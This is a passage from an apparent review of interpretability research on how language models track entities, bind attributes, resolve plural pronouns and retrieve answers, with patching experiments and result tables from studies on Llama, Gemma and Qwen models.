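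Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Fine-tuning two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, on arithmetic had also made them better at the box task.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
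| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. In Goat-7B, the 72 heads alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so the further training must have improved these heads or the MLPs, which were left running. The heads also kept their roles in the swapping tests.

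To locate the improvement, the researchers inserted head outputs from the arithmetic-trained models into Llama-7B while both read the same text. Inserting the value fetchers' outputs was enough to raise Llama-7B to the trained models' accuracy, but these heads come last, so their outputs already include any gains from earlier steps. Inserting the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that the position signal had improved too.

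The conclusion that further training made the same circuit more effective therefore holds for the core of the mechanism, but it isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers traced the circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72.

Faithfulness in this study is the circuit's accuracy divided by the model's. The 72 heads score 1.00, but they may not make the same mistakes as Llama-7B, which is wrong on a third of the items. The circuit in GPT-2 small mostly did not make the same mistakes as the full model, despite its high score.

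### Two accounts of a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) added a change of state. The prompt puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then gives an instruction to swap the items in Boxes R and S. It ends with a question about what Box R contains.

A model might rewrite its record at the swap, so that Box R now goes with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. It then only has to look up Box R to answer the question. Oh and Demberg call this a global state update.

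Alternatively, the model might leave the original pairs as they are, keep a note of the swap, and apply it only when a question requires it. They call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding. In their description, each box and its object share a binding ID, an abstract tag separate from the words. The rabbit's pair has tag 0, the sock's pair has tag 1 and the toy's pair has tag 2. A swap of pairs $i$ and $j$ changes the tag that the model looks for:

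$$\rho_{i,j}(i) = j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j) = i, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(k) = k \ \text{ for every other tag } k$$

The input to $\rho_{i,j}$ is the original tag of the box in the question, which is 0 for Box R. Swapping R and S gives $\rho_{0,1}(0) = 1$, so the answer is the sock, which has tag 1. For Box S, $\rho_{0,1}(1) = 0$, so the answer is the rabbit. For Box T, $\rho_{0,1}(2) = 2$, so the answer is still the toy.

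Both accounts predict the same answer to every question, so correct answers can't show which account is right. Oh and Demberg therefore intervened on four models from the Gemma and Llama families. They first swapped residual-stream states at one position and layer at a time.

In Gemma-2 9B, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt. Information about the two boxes took a different route, which began to matter only after the swap instruction. If the model had rewritten the record for Box R, information about the sock should have reached the answer through that new record.

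They also compared two places for the patch: the full stop after the swap instruction and the colon after "Answer". Patching at the full stop mainly affected the answer about one box, while patching at the colon had a stronger effect on the answers about all three. The strong effect at the colon is weak evidence, because the answer has to pass through the last position under either account. The limited effect at the full stop is stronger evidence, because a complete new record stored there should have changed the answers about the other boxes too. This test could still have missed a record spread over several tokens.

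### The heads that redirect retrieval

Researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma-2 9B. With every other head replaced by its average output, the circuit ranked the right object first 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads did so 34 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects. The circuit preserved the ranking better than the size of the right object's lead, which fell from an average of 8.87 logits in the full model to 2.76.

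Oh and Demberg borrowed a framework of head groups from Prakash and colleagues and extended it to five groups. The groups' names are partly interpretation. When the researchers removed heads that contributed little, none remained in one proposed group, which was supposed to record the link between a box and its object. They suggest that this link may already be in the residual stream by the time the circuit needs it.

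The evidence is much better for group B, the "dereferencer" heads, which are hypothesized to select where to read from. To test them, the researchers replaced only these heads' attention weights at the colon with weights from a text in which the answer was the first object listed. This redirected the model from the sock to the rabbit, the first object in the original text, and raised the rabbit's logit by 6.79.

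As a control, they took the weights from a text with the same arrangement but different objects, including an egg. The logit for "egg" rose by only 0.26. This is expected if the heads' attention determines where the model reads but doesn't carry the object itself. The evidence for Group B's label therefore includes an intervention on its attention as well as a picture of it. The same test supported this role in Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, but not clearly in Llama-3.2 3B.

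The retrieval resembles a lookback, which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes as matching a pointer at a later token to an address at an earlier one. If group B works this way, its queries should contain the tag to be matched, and its keys the tags of the stored pairs. Changing the tag in either the queries or the keys should then redirect attention, and changing both to match should cancel the effect.

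The last three columns of the table give the results as changes in the log ratio of attention to the wrong pair versus the right one. A value of 2.66 means that the ratio itself grew about 14-fold.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy: full model / circuit / random heads | Queries changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.34 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
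| Gemma-3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.34 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 / 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

The results for Gemma-2 9B fit the prediction well. In the Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention, changing the queries did little, and changing both did not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that both model families rebind at retrieval, but that Llama does so mainly through the keys.

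The evidence for the pattern in Gemma comes largely from one model. In Gemma-3 12B the effects were small, and changing the queries altered which pair received the most attention in 4 percent of cases, while a change in a random direction did so in 8 percent. The method also assumes that a tag corresponds to a simple direction in the query and key vectors. If the Llama models store tags in a more complicated way, the method would miss part of the mechanism.

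### Combining changes when the question comes

Oh and Demberg note that their result agrees with *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers longer series of operations. Tang and colleagues relied partly on probes, small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

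Probes applied to the last word of "Box 1 contains the" in CodeLlama-13B correctly predicted whether a given object was in Box 1 almost 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. Probes that predicted which of all the boxes held a given object were right less than 30 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 12. Both figures cover only objects that the text mentions. The last position therefore contained information about the queried box but no usable record of the others.

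If the model applied the operations to Box 1 one after another in successive layers, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that the models collect the relevant statements in parallel once the question is clear.

The model might also build up a record of a box's contents at the operations themselves. The researchers probed for one at the box number in each operation, with poor results. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were there. The researchers tested only the last layer at these positions, so this does not rule out a record in earlier layers.

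The models were also not very good at the task in the form the researchers probed. After one change to a box, CodeLlama-13B listed its exact contents in 12.6 percent of cases, even with empty boxes excluded. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 28.8 percent of cases with empty boxes included. The same model reached 91.3 percent with two worked examples in the prompt, but the probing experiments used no examples. The search for an order across layers counted only items the model answered correctly, which makes that result more convincing.

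Performance on boxes may not carry over to ordinary stories. Drożdż and Heilbron found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored close to 100 percent on short narratives with up to four moving objects. They measured only the models' answers, so their results don't establish whether the models updated a record as they read.

### Putting in and taking out

Tang and colleagues also used path patching in CodeLlama-13B to trace individual operations. For "Put the watch into Box 1", they found the same four kinds of heads that Prakash and colleagues had described. The heads near the output overlapped with those for the initial list of contents, but the earlier groups were mostly different heads. Swapping tests suggested that the earliest group nevertheless did the same job in both cases, linking an object to a box.

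This circuit accounts for the first object the model names, which was right 91 percent of the time. The complete answer was right only 19 percent of the time, because the model usually named only the original contents or only the added objects.

Removal works differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model gave the jar a lower probability relative to other objects, even when asked about another box. The researchers suspected that the model marks the jar as removed from the whole scene rather than just from Box 2.

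Probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2", and were at first more accurate at "2", where the model has seen which box is meant. But erasing the information at "2" did not change the answer, while erasing it at "jar" in early layers made the model name the jar again. Someone relying on the probes alone would have located the mechanism at the wrong token.

In the original task this shortcut does no harm, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues used it to predict errors in new situations:

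- **The same kind of object is in two boxes.** After the text removes a pill from Box 0, the model should still list the pill in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 56 percent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 percent.
- **The instruction names the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, but the text says to remove it from Box 0. The models left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 and 49 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since a person might also take the instruction for a slip and remove the hat.
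- **The object comes back.** The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62 percent of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B in only 1 percent.

Erasing the removal mark corrected 59 to 74 percent of the errors in the first two situations, but only 24 percent of CodeLlama-13B's errors with returning objects, where the model also has to account for the order of the operations. Llama-3.1-70B made almost no errors of that kind, so its larger size or different training must have let it work around the shortcut. The researchers could not trace the full circuit for removal in either model.

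### Evidence for updating along the way

Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in each operation discourages models from updating a record, because they can always copy the answer from the text. Oh and Demberg used a swap instruction that names only the boxes and still found no full update. However, their text has just one relevant swap, so a model gains little by working out the result in advance.

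Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used long series of rearrangements instead. They trained or fine-tuned models to give the order of a set of objects after each one. Here too they found no sign that models go through the changes one at a time. The models did combine changes before the last layer, in growing blocks. With four rearrangements $a_0$ to $a_3$, this works because

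$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

One layer can combine neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, and the next can combine the results. Each such layer doubles the number of rearrangements combined, so eight rearrangements need about three of these layers. Some models also began by working out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders.

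This is the best evidence in these studies that a transformer can build up the effect of changes across layers, and it comes from patching as well as probes. But the models were trained specifically on the task, and they built up a combined instruction for rearranging the objects rather than a description of the scene after each step.

Earlier evidence that models trained on ordinary text track changes in a scene has not held up well. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas reported that a probe could read the contents of 75 to 76 percent of beakers in a story about pouring liquids. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that 87.6 percent of the cases were trivial, because the beaker either had not changed or was empty. On the remaining cases, the probe was right 3.1 percent of the time.

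### Choosing between "her" and "them"

Pronouns require a different kind of tracking. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "them" for both women or "her" for one. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) looked for the attention heads that determine this choice in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads.

They first measured which phrases favour "them". The table gives the probability of the plural pronoun minus the probability of the singular one, calculated from their statistical model for cases with either one person or two people of different genders.

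| Mary is mentioned together with … | Linked by "and" | Linked by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| another named person | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Positive numbers indicate a preference for "them". Both the linking word and the similarity of the two entities affect this preference, as they do in experiments with human readers. Replacing "and" with "with" has less effect in the bike example, where the model already strongly prefers the singular.

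For the patching experiments, the researchers kept only sentences for which the model predicted "them". They then inserted states from matching sentences with "bike" in place of "sister", or "with" in place of "and", and measured how far the probability of "them" fell. They identified three groups of heads this way.

The **pronoun selection heads** are heads 12 and 13 in layer 23, the only layer whose attention directly affected the choice of pronoun. Patching shows that these heads affect the choice, and they are named for their attention pattern. At the last word, "at", they attend to both Mary and the sister when the plural is likely, and mainly to Mary when the sentence mentions a bike. The more head 12 favoured the second entity, the more the model favoured "them", with a correlation of 0.78. This correlation is consistent with the heads' proposed role but doesn't test it.

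The **plurality formation heads** in earlier layers may identify which entities form a group. In patching experiments, several heads in layers 15 to 21 affected the value vector that the selection heads read at "sister". Head 9 in layer 17 had the strongest effect. From the token "at", this head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but it barely attends to the sister when the linking word is "with".

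The attention at "at" that gave the head its name can't explain the effect that the patching measured. Information in this kind of transformer moves only forward through the text, so what the head writes at "at" can't reach the earlier word "sister". The head may also do something relevant at "sister", but its attention at "at" doesn't show what.

The **pronoun interpretation head**, head 6 in layer 13, comes closest to ordinary coreference. In its attention pattern, "her" points to Mary and "he" to John. When the researchers added "them" to the sentence, "them" pointed to the whole phrase. Patching this head changed the difference in probability by about 25 percent, but the claim that it tracks which person each pronoun refers to rests on attention. Dang and colleagues present this role as a hypothesis and suspect that the head does not directly help predict the pronoun.

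This circuit also differs from those for names and boxes in how the final heads receive information. Changing the queries of the selection heads had no effect, while changing their keys and values at "sister" strongly reduced the probability of "them". Apparently, the last word doesn't determine where these heads attend, and they rely instead on information already stored at the second entity.

The researchers found similar attention patterns with another sentence template, in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and in GPT-2 medium. They did not try to extract a complete circuit, and they examined the MLPs only briefly. Patching a late MLP strongly affected the probability of "them", but the researchers don't know what that MLP contributes.

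They are also unsure whether the circuit is specific to coreference. Replacing "sister" with "bike" changes whether the second noun is a person, so heads that only detect this difference could pass many of the same tests. The output is similarly ambiguous, because "her" could refer to Mary or to her sister, and the experiment counts both as the same answer.

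## How models mark which things belong together

Tracing attention heads shows which components carry information about an entity, but often not how the vectors encode it. The idea of binding IDs, which Oh and Demberg use to describe swaps, comes from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Feng and Steinhardt looked for these tags in the residual stream without first identifying which heads write or read them.

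Most of their tests use pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". The model has to say which city Bob lives in. It can learn during training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this text connects Bob with Thailand, so the connection must be in the vectors the model computes as it reads.

### Content plus a binding ID

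Feng and Steinhardt proposed that both members of a pair receive the same binding ID, and that the model simply adds this ID to their content. If the first pair has ID 0 and the second has ID 1, the states at the four words are roughly:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{Alice}} &= f(\text{Alice}) + b(0), & \quad z_{\text{France}} &= g(\text{France}) + c(0) \\
z_{\text{Bob}} &= f(\text{Bob}) + b(1), & \quad z_{\text{Thailand}} &= g(\text{Thailand}) + c(1)
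\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f$ and $g$ give the content of a person and a country, while $b(k)$ and $c(k)$ are the vectors that mark each with ID $k$. The vectors $b(1)$ and $c(1)$ can differ, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's ID and retrieves the country with the same ID.

If this is right, researchers should be able to change who lives where without changing any names. They can't read an ID vector directly, because every state also contains content. But the content averages out over many texts. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to calculate the average state at the second country minus the average state at the first, which leaves

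$$\Delta = c(1) - c(0)$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the state at "France" gives $g(\text{France}) + c(1)$, so France has Bob's ID. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the state at "Thailand" gives it Alice's ID. The model should then answer "Paris" for Bob and "Bangkok" for Alice. Switching the two people's IDs instead should have the same effect. Switching both the people's and the countries' IDs should restore the original answers, because Alice and France would then share ID 1.

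The table shows how often Llama-30B still gave the answer that fits the original text.

| IDs switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the last row, random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with accuracy staying between 0.97 and 1.00, which shows that the added vectors didn't just damage the states. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) makes a similar switch at the name in the question, using names that played no part in calculating the ID vectors.

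### Tests of factorisation and position

The account also predicts that the information is factorised, meaning that the state at "France" contains everything about the country that the model needs to answer. Suppose another text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. The state at "Italy" should contain Italy's content and ID 0. If this state replaces the one at "France", the model should place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok.

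Feng and Steinhardt made such replacements at every layer and kept the states at the other names and countries fixed so that the change could not spread to them. The results matched the prediction. When they also replaced the first person's state, the model connected the new person with the new country. The model then gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate cities when asked about the original person.

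The other prediction is position independence, which means the model should match IDs rather than places in the text. Llama applies position information inside each attention head, so the researchers could change a state's apparent position without changing its content. They gradually moved the two people's states past each other until they had traded positions. The model's answers barely changed, but they would have switched if it had paired people with countries by location.

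Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country appeared later, no matter which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general bias towards later words and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

The test shows that the model doesn't rely on the words' current positions when it answers. But binding IDs could still depend on the original order, because the researchers moved states that already contained their IDs. For example, an ID could record that Alice was the first person mentioned in the text.

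### How widely models use binding IDs

Switching IDs worked in both the Pythia and Llama families, and better in larger models. IDs also transferred between tasks. In a test with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added differences calculated from other texts.

| Source of the ID differences | Accuracy (chance is 0.33) |
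|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Lists of people and countries joined by "respectively" | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

The "respectively" texts name all the people before any of the countries. IDs from these texts worked almost as well as the task's own IDs, so an ID does not only mark that two words appear in the same sentence.

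In Llama-13B, many new combinations of the model's own ID vectors also worked as IDs, provided that the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart. When the IDs were too close together, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs. This suggests that IDs are points in a continuous space rather than a fixed set of labels.

Models do not use binding IDs for every task. In a multiple-choice task, a version of Llama-13B trained to follow instructions first read the options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then had to classify a film review. The researchers replaced only the states at the end of each option word and the space after it, using states from a prompt with the letters exchanged. This changed nearly all the answers. According to the binding-ID account, these states contain the option word and its ID, which were the same in both prompts, so replacing them should not have changed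 the answers. The model apparently stored the letter itself at the option word.

### Binding by order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that binding depends on an ordering ID, which records whether something came first, second or third among things of its type. They used the same kind of seven-box list as Prakash and colleagues, such as one that begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ends with "Box Z contains the".

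Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, was run on Llama-2 7B's states at the box letter in the final phrase of 1,000 such texts. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, one direction ordered the boxes by their place in the list, regardless of their letters.

To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the state for the first box along it in equal steps. The table shows the result for one text.

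| Steps along the direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places further down the list | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer for Box Z | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

Only the third step gave an unexpected answer. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list corresponds to a range of values along the direction, so steps of equal size can stay within one range or skip one. Averaged over many texts, each object's logit was highest at roughly the predicted step. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen and Pythia models.

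Adding filler words at the start of a text moves every box to a later token position but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The boxes' values along the direction correlated strongly with their order and hardly at all with the amount of filler.

The direction doesn't show whether two things belong together. Dai and colleagues also wrote texts in which a box and an object are merely "scattered around", with neither inside the other. Boxes and objects with the same place in the order still had matching values, and the correlation was only slightly weaker. A model that pairs things by these values would need other information to tell whether the coffee is in Box Z or just near it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that order also becomes an unreliable guide in the middle of long lists.

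### From a line to a grid

A place in one list is enough if every box holds one object. It isn't enough for a text that gives several facts about each person. In an example from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Phoenix and Perm both belong with Sean, so the model also has to record how each city relates to him. The researchers propose that it uses two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation:

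| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity 1: Sean** | Phoenix | Perm |
| **Entity 2: Jose** | Austin | Berlin |

Their main texts had three entities with four facts each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote these facts as short stories to make the sentences less repetitive. The researchers then tried to predict both numbers from the state at each city, job or other attribute. In the middle layers of Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a linear method did this almost perfectly with only two to five directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the states formed a rough grid.

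To test whether the model uses the grid, they moved the state at a word such as "Berlin" to many points on it and asked a question of the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The logit for "Berlin" was highest when its state was in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2, and fell smoothly as the state moved away. Large changes along the grid directions greatly reduced accuracy, while changes along random directions had little or no effect.

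The model has to get the relation from "Perm", the answer in the example, because the question doesn't state it, and has to get the entity from "Jose". When the researchers changed the relation number at the example answer, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the answer for the next relation rose.

The 2026 account differs from the 2024 one in more than the number of dimensions. The 2024 study examined only states in the question, so it could not show how the model marks items in the text before it. The 2026 study found the grid at the attributes themselves. It also found that the relation number doesn't depend on order alone. Attributes with similar relations, such as a job someone hates and another they dislike, have similar positions on the grid.

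It is less clear whether the model uses the same grid for every subject. Directions learned from stories about cities did not always work for stories about jobs or products. Dai and colleagues corrected for this by shifting the states, which they interpret as a sign that the grids have the same structure in different places. However, they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which guarantees that the cells' averages line up, so the better fit alone is weak evidence that the grids match.

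Neither study by this team explains how the model creates the numbers. Feng and Steinhardt suspected that attention heads compare binding IDs through their queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compared how queries and keys in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B vary together when a chosen feature matches and when it doesn't. A few directions carried the binding information. The method can find only features that researchers think to look for.

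### Following a pointer to an address

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* uses ordering IDs to explain, step by step, how a model gets from a story to an answer. It introduces CausalToM, a dataset of short stories. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think or know. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

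The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because the story doesn't say that Bob saw Carla fill it. The prompt states this rule, so the task tests whether a model can apply the rule, not whether it can work it out. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, was right 95 percent of the time on stories like this one.

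The proposed mechanism, a lookback, has four parts:

- The **source** is a reference at an early token, such as an ordering ID that marks Carla as the second character.
- The **address** is a copy of this reference at another token in the story.
- The **payload** is information stored at the same token as the address, which the model may need later.
- The **pointer** is another copy of the reference, at the later token where the model needs the payload.

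An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the token with the address and copies the payload to the current position. This arrangement is useful because the story comes before the question. The model can label information for later use without preparing an answer to every possible question.

The model answers the question about Carla's cup with two lookbacks, one after the other:

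1. In the **binding lookback**, the address is at "coffee" and consists of the ordering IDs for the second character and the second object. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the final token and serve as the pointer. The payload is not yet the word "coffee" but the ordering ID for the second drink.
2. In the **answer lookback**, this ordering ID becomes the pointer. It matches the drink's own ordering ID at "coffee", and the payload is now the word itself.

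### An answer that is wrong for both stories

If this account is correct, the final token should at some stage contain the drink's place in the story but not its name. The researchers tested this with a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills the cup with tea. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains, but the right answer changes from "coffee" to "tea".

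They took the residual stream at the final token, the colon after "Answer", from the run on the second story and inserted it into the run on the original. The result should depend on what that state contains:

| Content of the inserted state | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | Coffee, because the names are the same in both stories |
| The word for the drink | Tea |
| The drink's place in the order, which is first | Beer, the first drink in the original story |

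"Beer" is the most informative result. It is the wrong answer to the original question, and the second story doesn't mention beer, so the model could not have kept it from its original answer or copied it from the second story.

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The answer lookback therefore seems to take place between layers 52 and 56 of this 80-layer model. Replacing the whole vector gave the same results as replacing only a learned part of it, which is reassuring because patching only part of a vector can create an effect that the model doesn't normally rely on.

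Carla, the cup and the tea all come first in the second story, so this patch does not show which one's place in the order the state contains. The division into two lookbacks therefore also depends on experiments at other tokens.

In one of these, the second story had the same words, but its two main sentences were swapped. The researchers replaced the state at each drink with the state at the same drink in the swapped story, which changed only the information about order. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer", so the states at the drinks must contain more than the drinks' names.

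Another experiment provides good evidence that the model makes two copies of the source. The researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. If the address and the pointer are both copies of these IDs, both should change and still match, so the answer should stay the same. As predicted, the answer did not reliably switch. But when the researchers kept the states at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer did switch for layers 20 to 34.

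Unlike an induction head, a lookback needs two copies. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the copy of "Aunt" stored at "Sally" works like an address, and the second "Aunt" matches it without a pointer from elsewhere because it is the same word. In the restaurant story, the final colon has nothing in common with "coffee" until other heads copy the ordering IDs to the colon. A lookback can therefore connect two tokens even if neither repeats the other or follows a repetition.

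### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob then knows about the coffee, so the right answer to the question about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers propose that the model handles this with a **visibility lookback**, in which it gives the sentence about who can see whom its own tag, a visibility ID. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer.

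They tested this by inserting states from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which Bob could not:

| Tokens patched | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about visibility | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From about 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two patches worked only when combined, as the account predicts if the address and the pointer have to match at that stage. The content of the payload is less clear. Based on an experiment that blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the researchers speculate that the payload identifies the character being observed.

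*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares beliefs that a model has to infer with beliefs that the text states outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". For the inferred beliefs, the text said which of two painters Anna could see, and switching the painter changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 percent of cases. When the belief was stated, adding a sentence about visibility never changed the answer, so a stated belief apparently doesn't require a visibility lookback. However, this experiment changed only the text, so it doesn't show which internal steps produce an inferred belief.

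Steele and colleagues swapped parts of the model's internal states and found that it stores the colour in largely the same directions for both kinds of belief. These directions also controlled answers about the cup's real colour, so they don't determine whether the model reports a belief or a fact. That choice depended on other directions at the end of the question. Removing those from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2 7B reduced its accuracy on beliefs from 96 percent to zero. This is evidence that they matter even when researchers don't insert states from another text.

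### How far the lookback results extend

The lookback experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they show how Llama-3-70B-Instruct succeeds but not why it fails. Many models fail often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, was right on only 31 percent of the stories with visibility sentences. The stories also come from four templates, with two characters, two containers and two drinks. With two of each, a state that means "second" is hard to distinguish from one that means "last" or "not the first".

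The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same pattern, although they patched only whole vectors in these models. In stories with three characters, containers and drinks, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still appeared to use the binding and answer lookbacks. But none of the three models could reliably solve the three-character stories with visibility sentences, so the researchers did not trace the visibility lookback in those stories.

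They also ran some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing dataset of more varied stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer for the answer lookback appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the ranges for CausalToM. However, the model encoded the pointer along very different directions in the two datasets. So the same steps may carry over to other stories, even though the directions found in one dataset do not.

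## Experiments that set rival retrieval mechanisms against each other

Ordering IDs explain retrieval well in short texts, but a model could also find the answer in other ways. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves. It could find "tea" by looking for the fourth pair or for the pair that contains Tim.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger distinguished between the proposed retrieval mechanisms by choosing a second text so that each mechanism would produce a different answer after patching.

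| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | Tea |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | Pie |

The researchers take the residual stream at the last token of the second text and insert it into the run on the original, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. What the model then says depends on what that state contains:

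- **Positional mechanism: jam.** The state contains the place of the pair in question. Ann's pair comes second in the second text, and the second food in the original is jam.
- **Lexical mechanism: ale.** The state contains the name "Ann", and Ann loves ale in the original.
- **Reflexive mechanism: pie.** The state contains a pointer to the answer, "pie", which the model can also find in the original.

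If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

### Why a model needs a pointer to the answer

The reflexive mechanism exists because a token can't read from later tokens. It looks redundant, since a model that can point to "pie" could apparently just output it. This restriction causes no difficulty when the question is what Tim loves, because "tea" comes after "Tim". The state at "tea" can therefore contain information about Tim, and a search for Tim will find it.

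"Who loves tea?" is harder because the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea". The state at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea, and a search for tea won't lead there. The researchers propose that the model instead carries a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". They suggest that when the question repeats "tea", the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" to the question and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to retrieve "Tim".

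Experiments that blocked attention in Gemma 2 2B provide evidence for this route. When the answer came first in its pair, preventing the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it cut accuracy to 6 percent, even though the block covered only layers 8 to 12. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even if the word in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed items in any layer. The lexical search apparently needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive pointer has to come from the list.

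The patching test doesn't show whether the inserted state points to the answer or already contains it, because "pie" is also the answer to the second text. The researchers therefore changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the original never mentions. If the state contained the word "cod", the model should output "cod", whereas a pointer to cod would have no target in the original.

In tests of this kind, the model did not give the new answer when the researchers patched the earlier state, but it did when they patched one layer later. The model can therefore output a word that is missing from the text. These results are good evidence that the earlier state refers to the answer without yet containing it.

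### Position becomes unreliable in long lists

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They wrote ten tasks, nine of which have three items per group, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. They ran two tasks on all nine models and all ten on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B.

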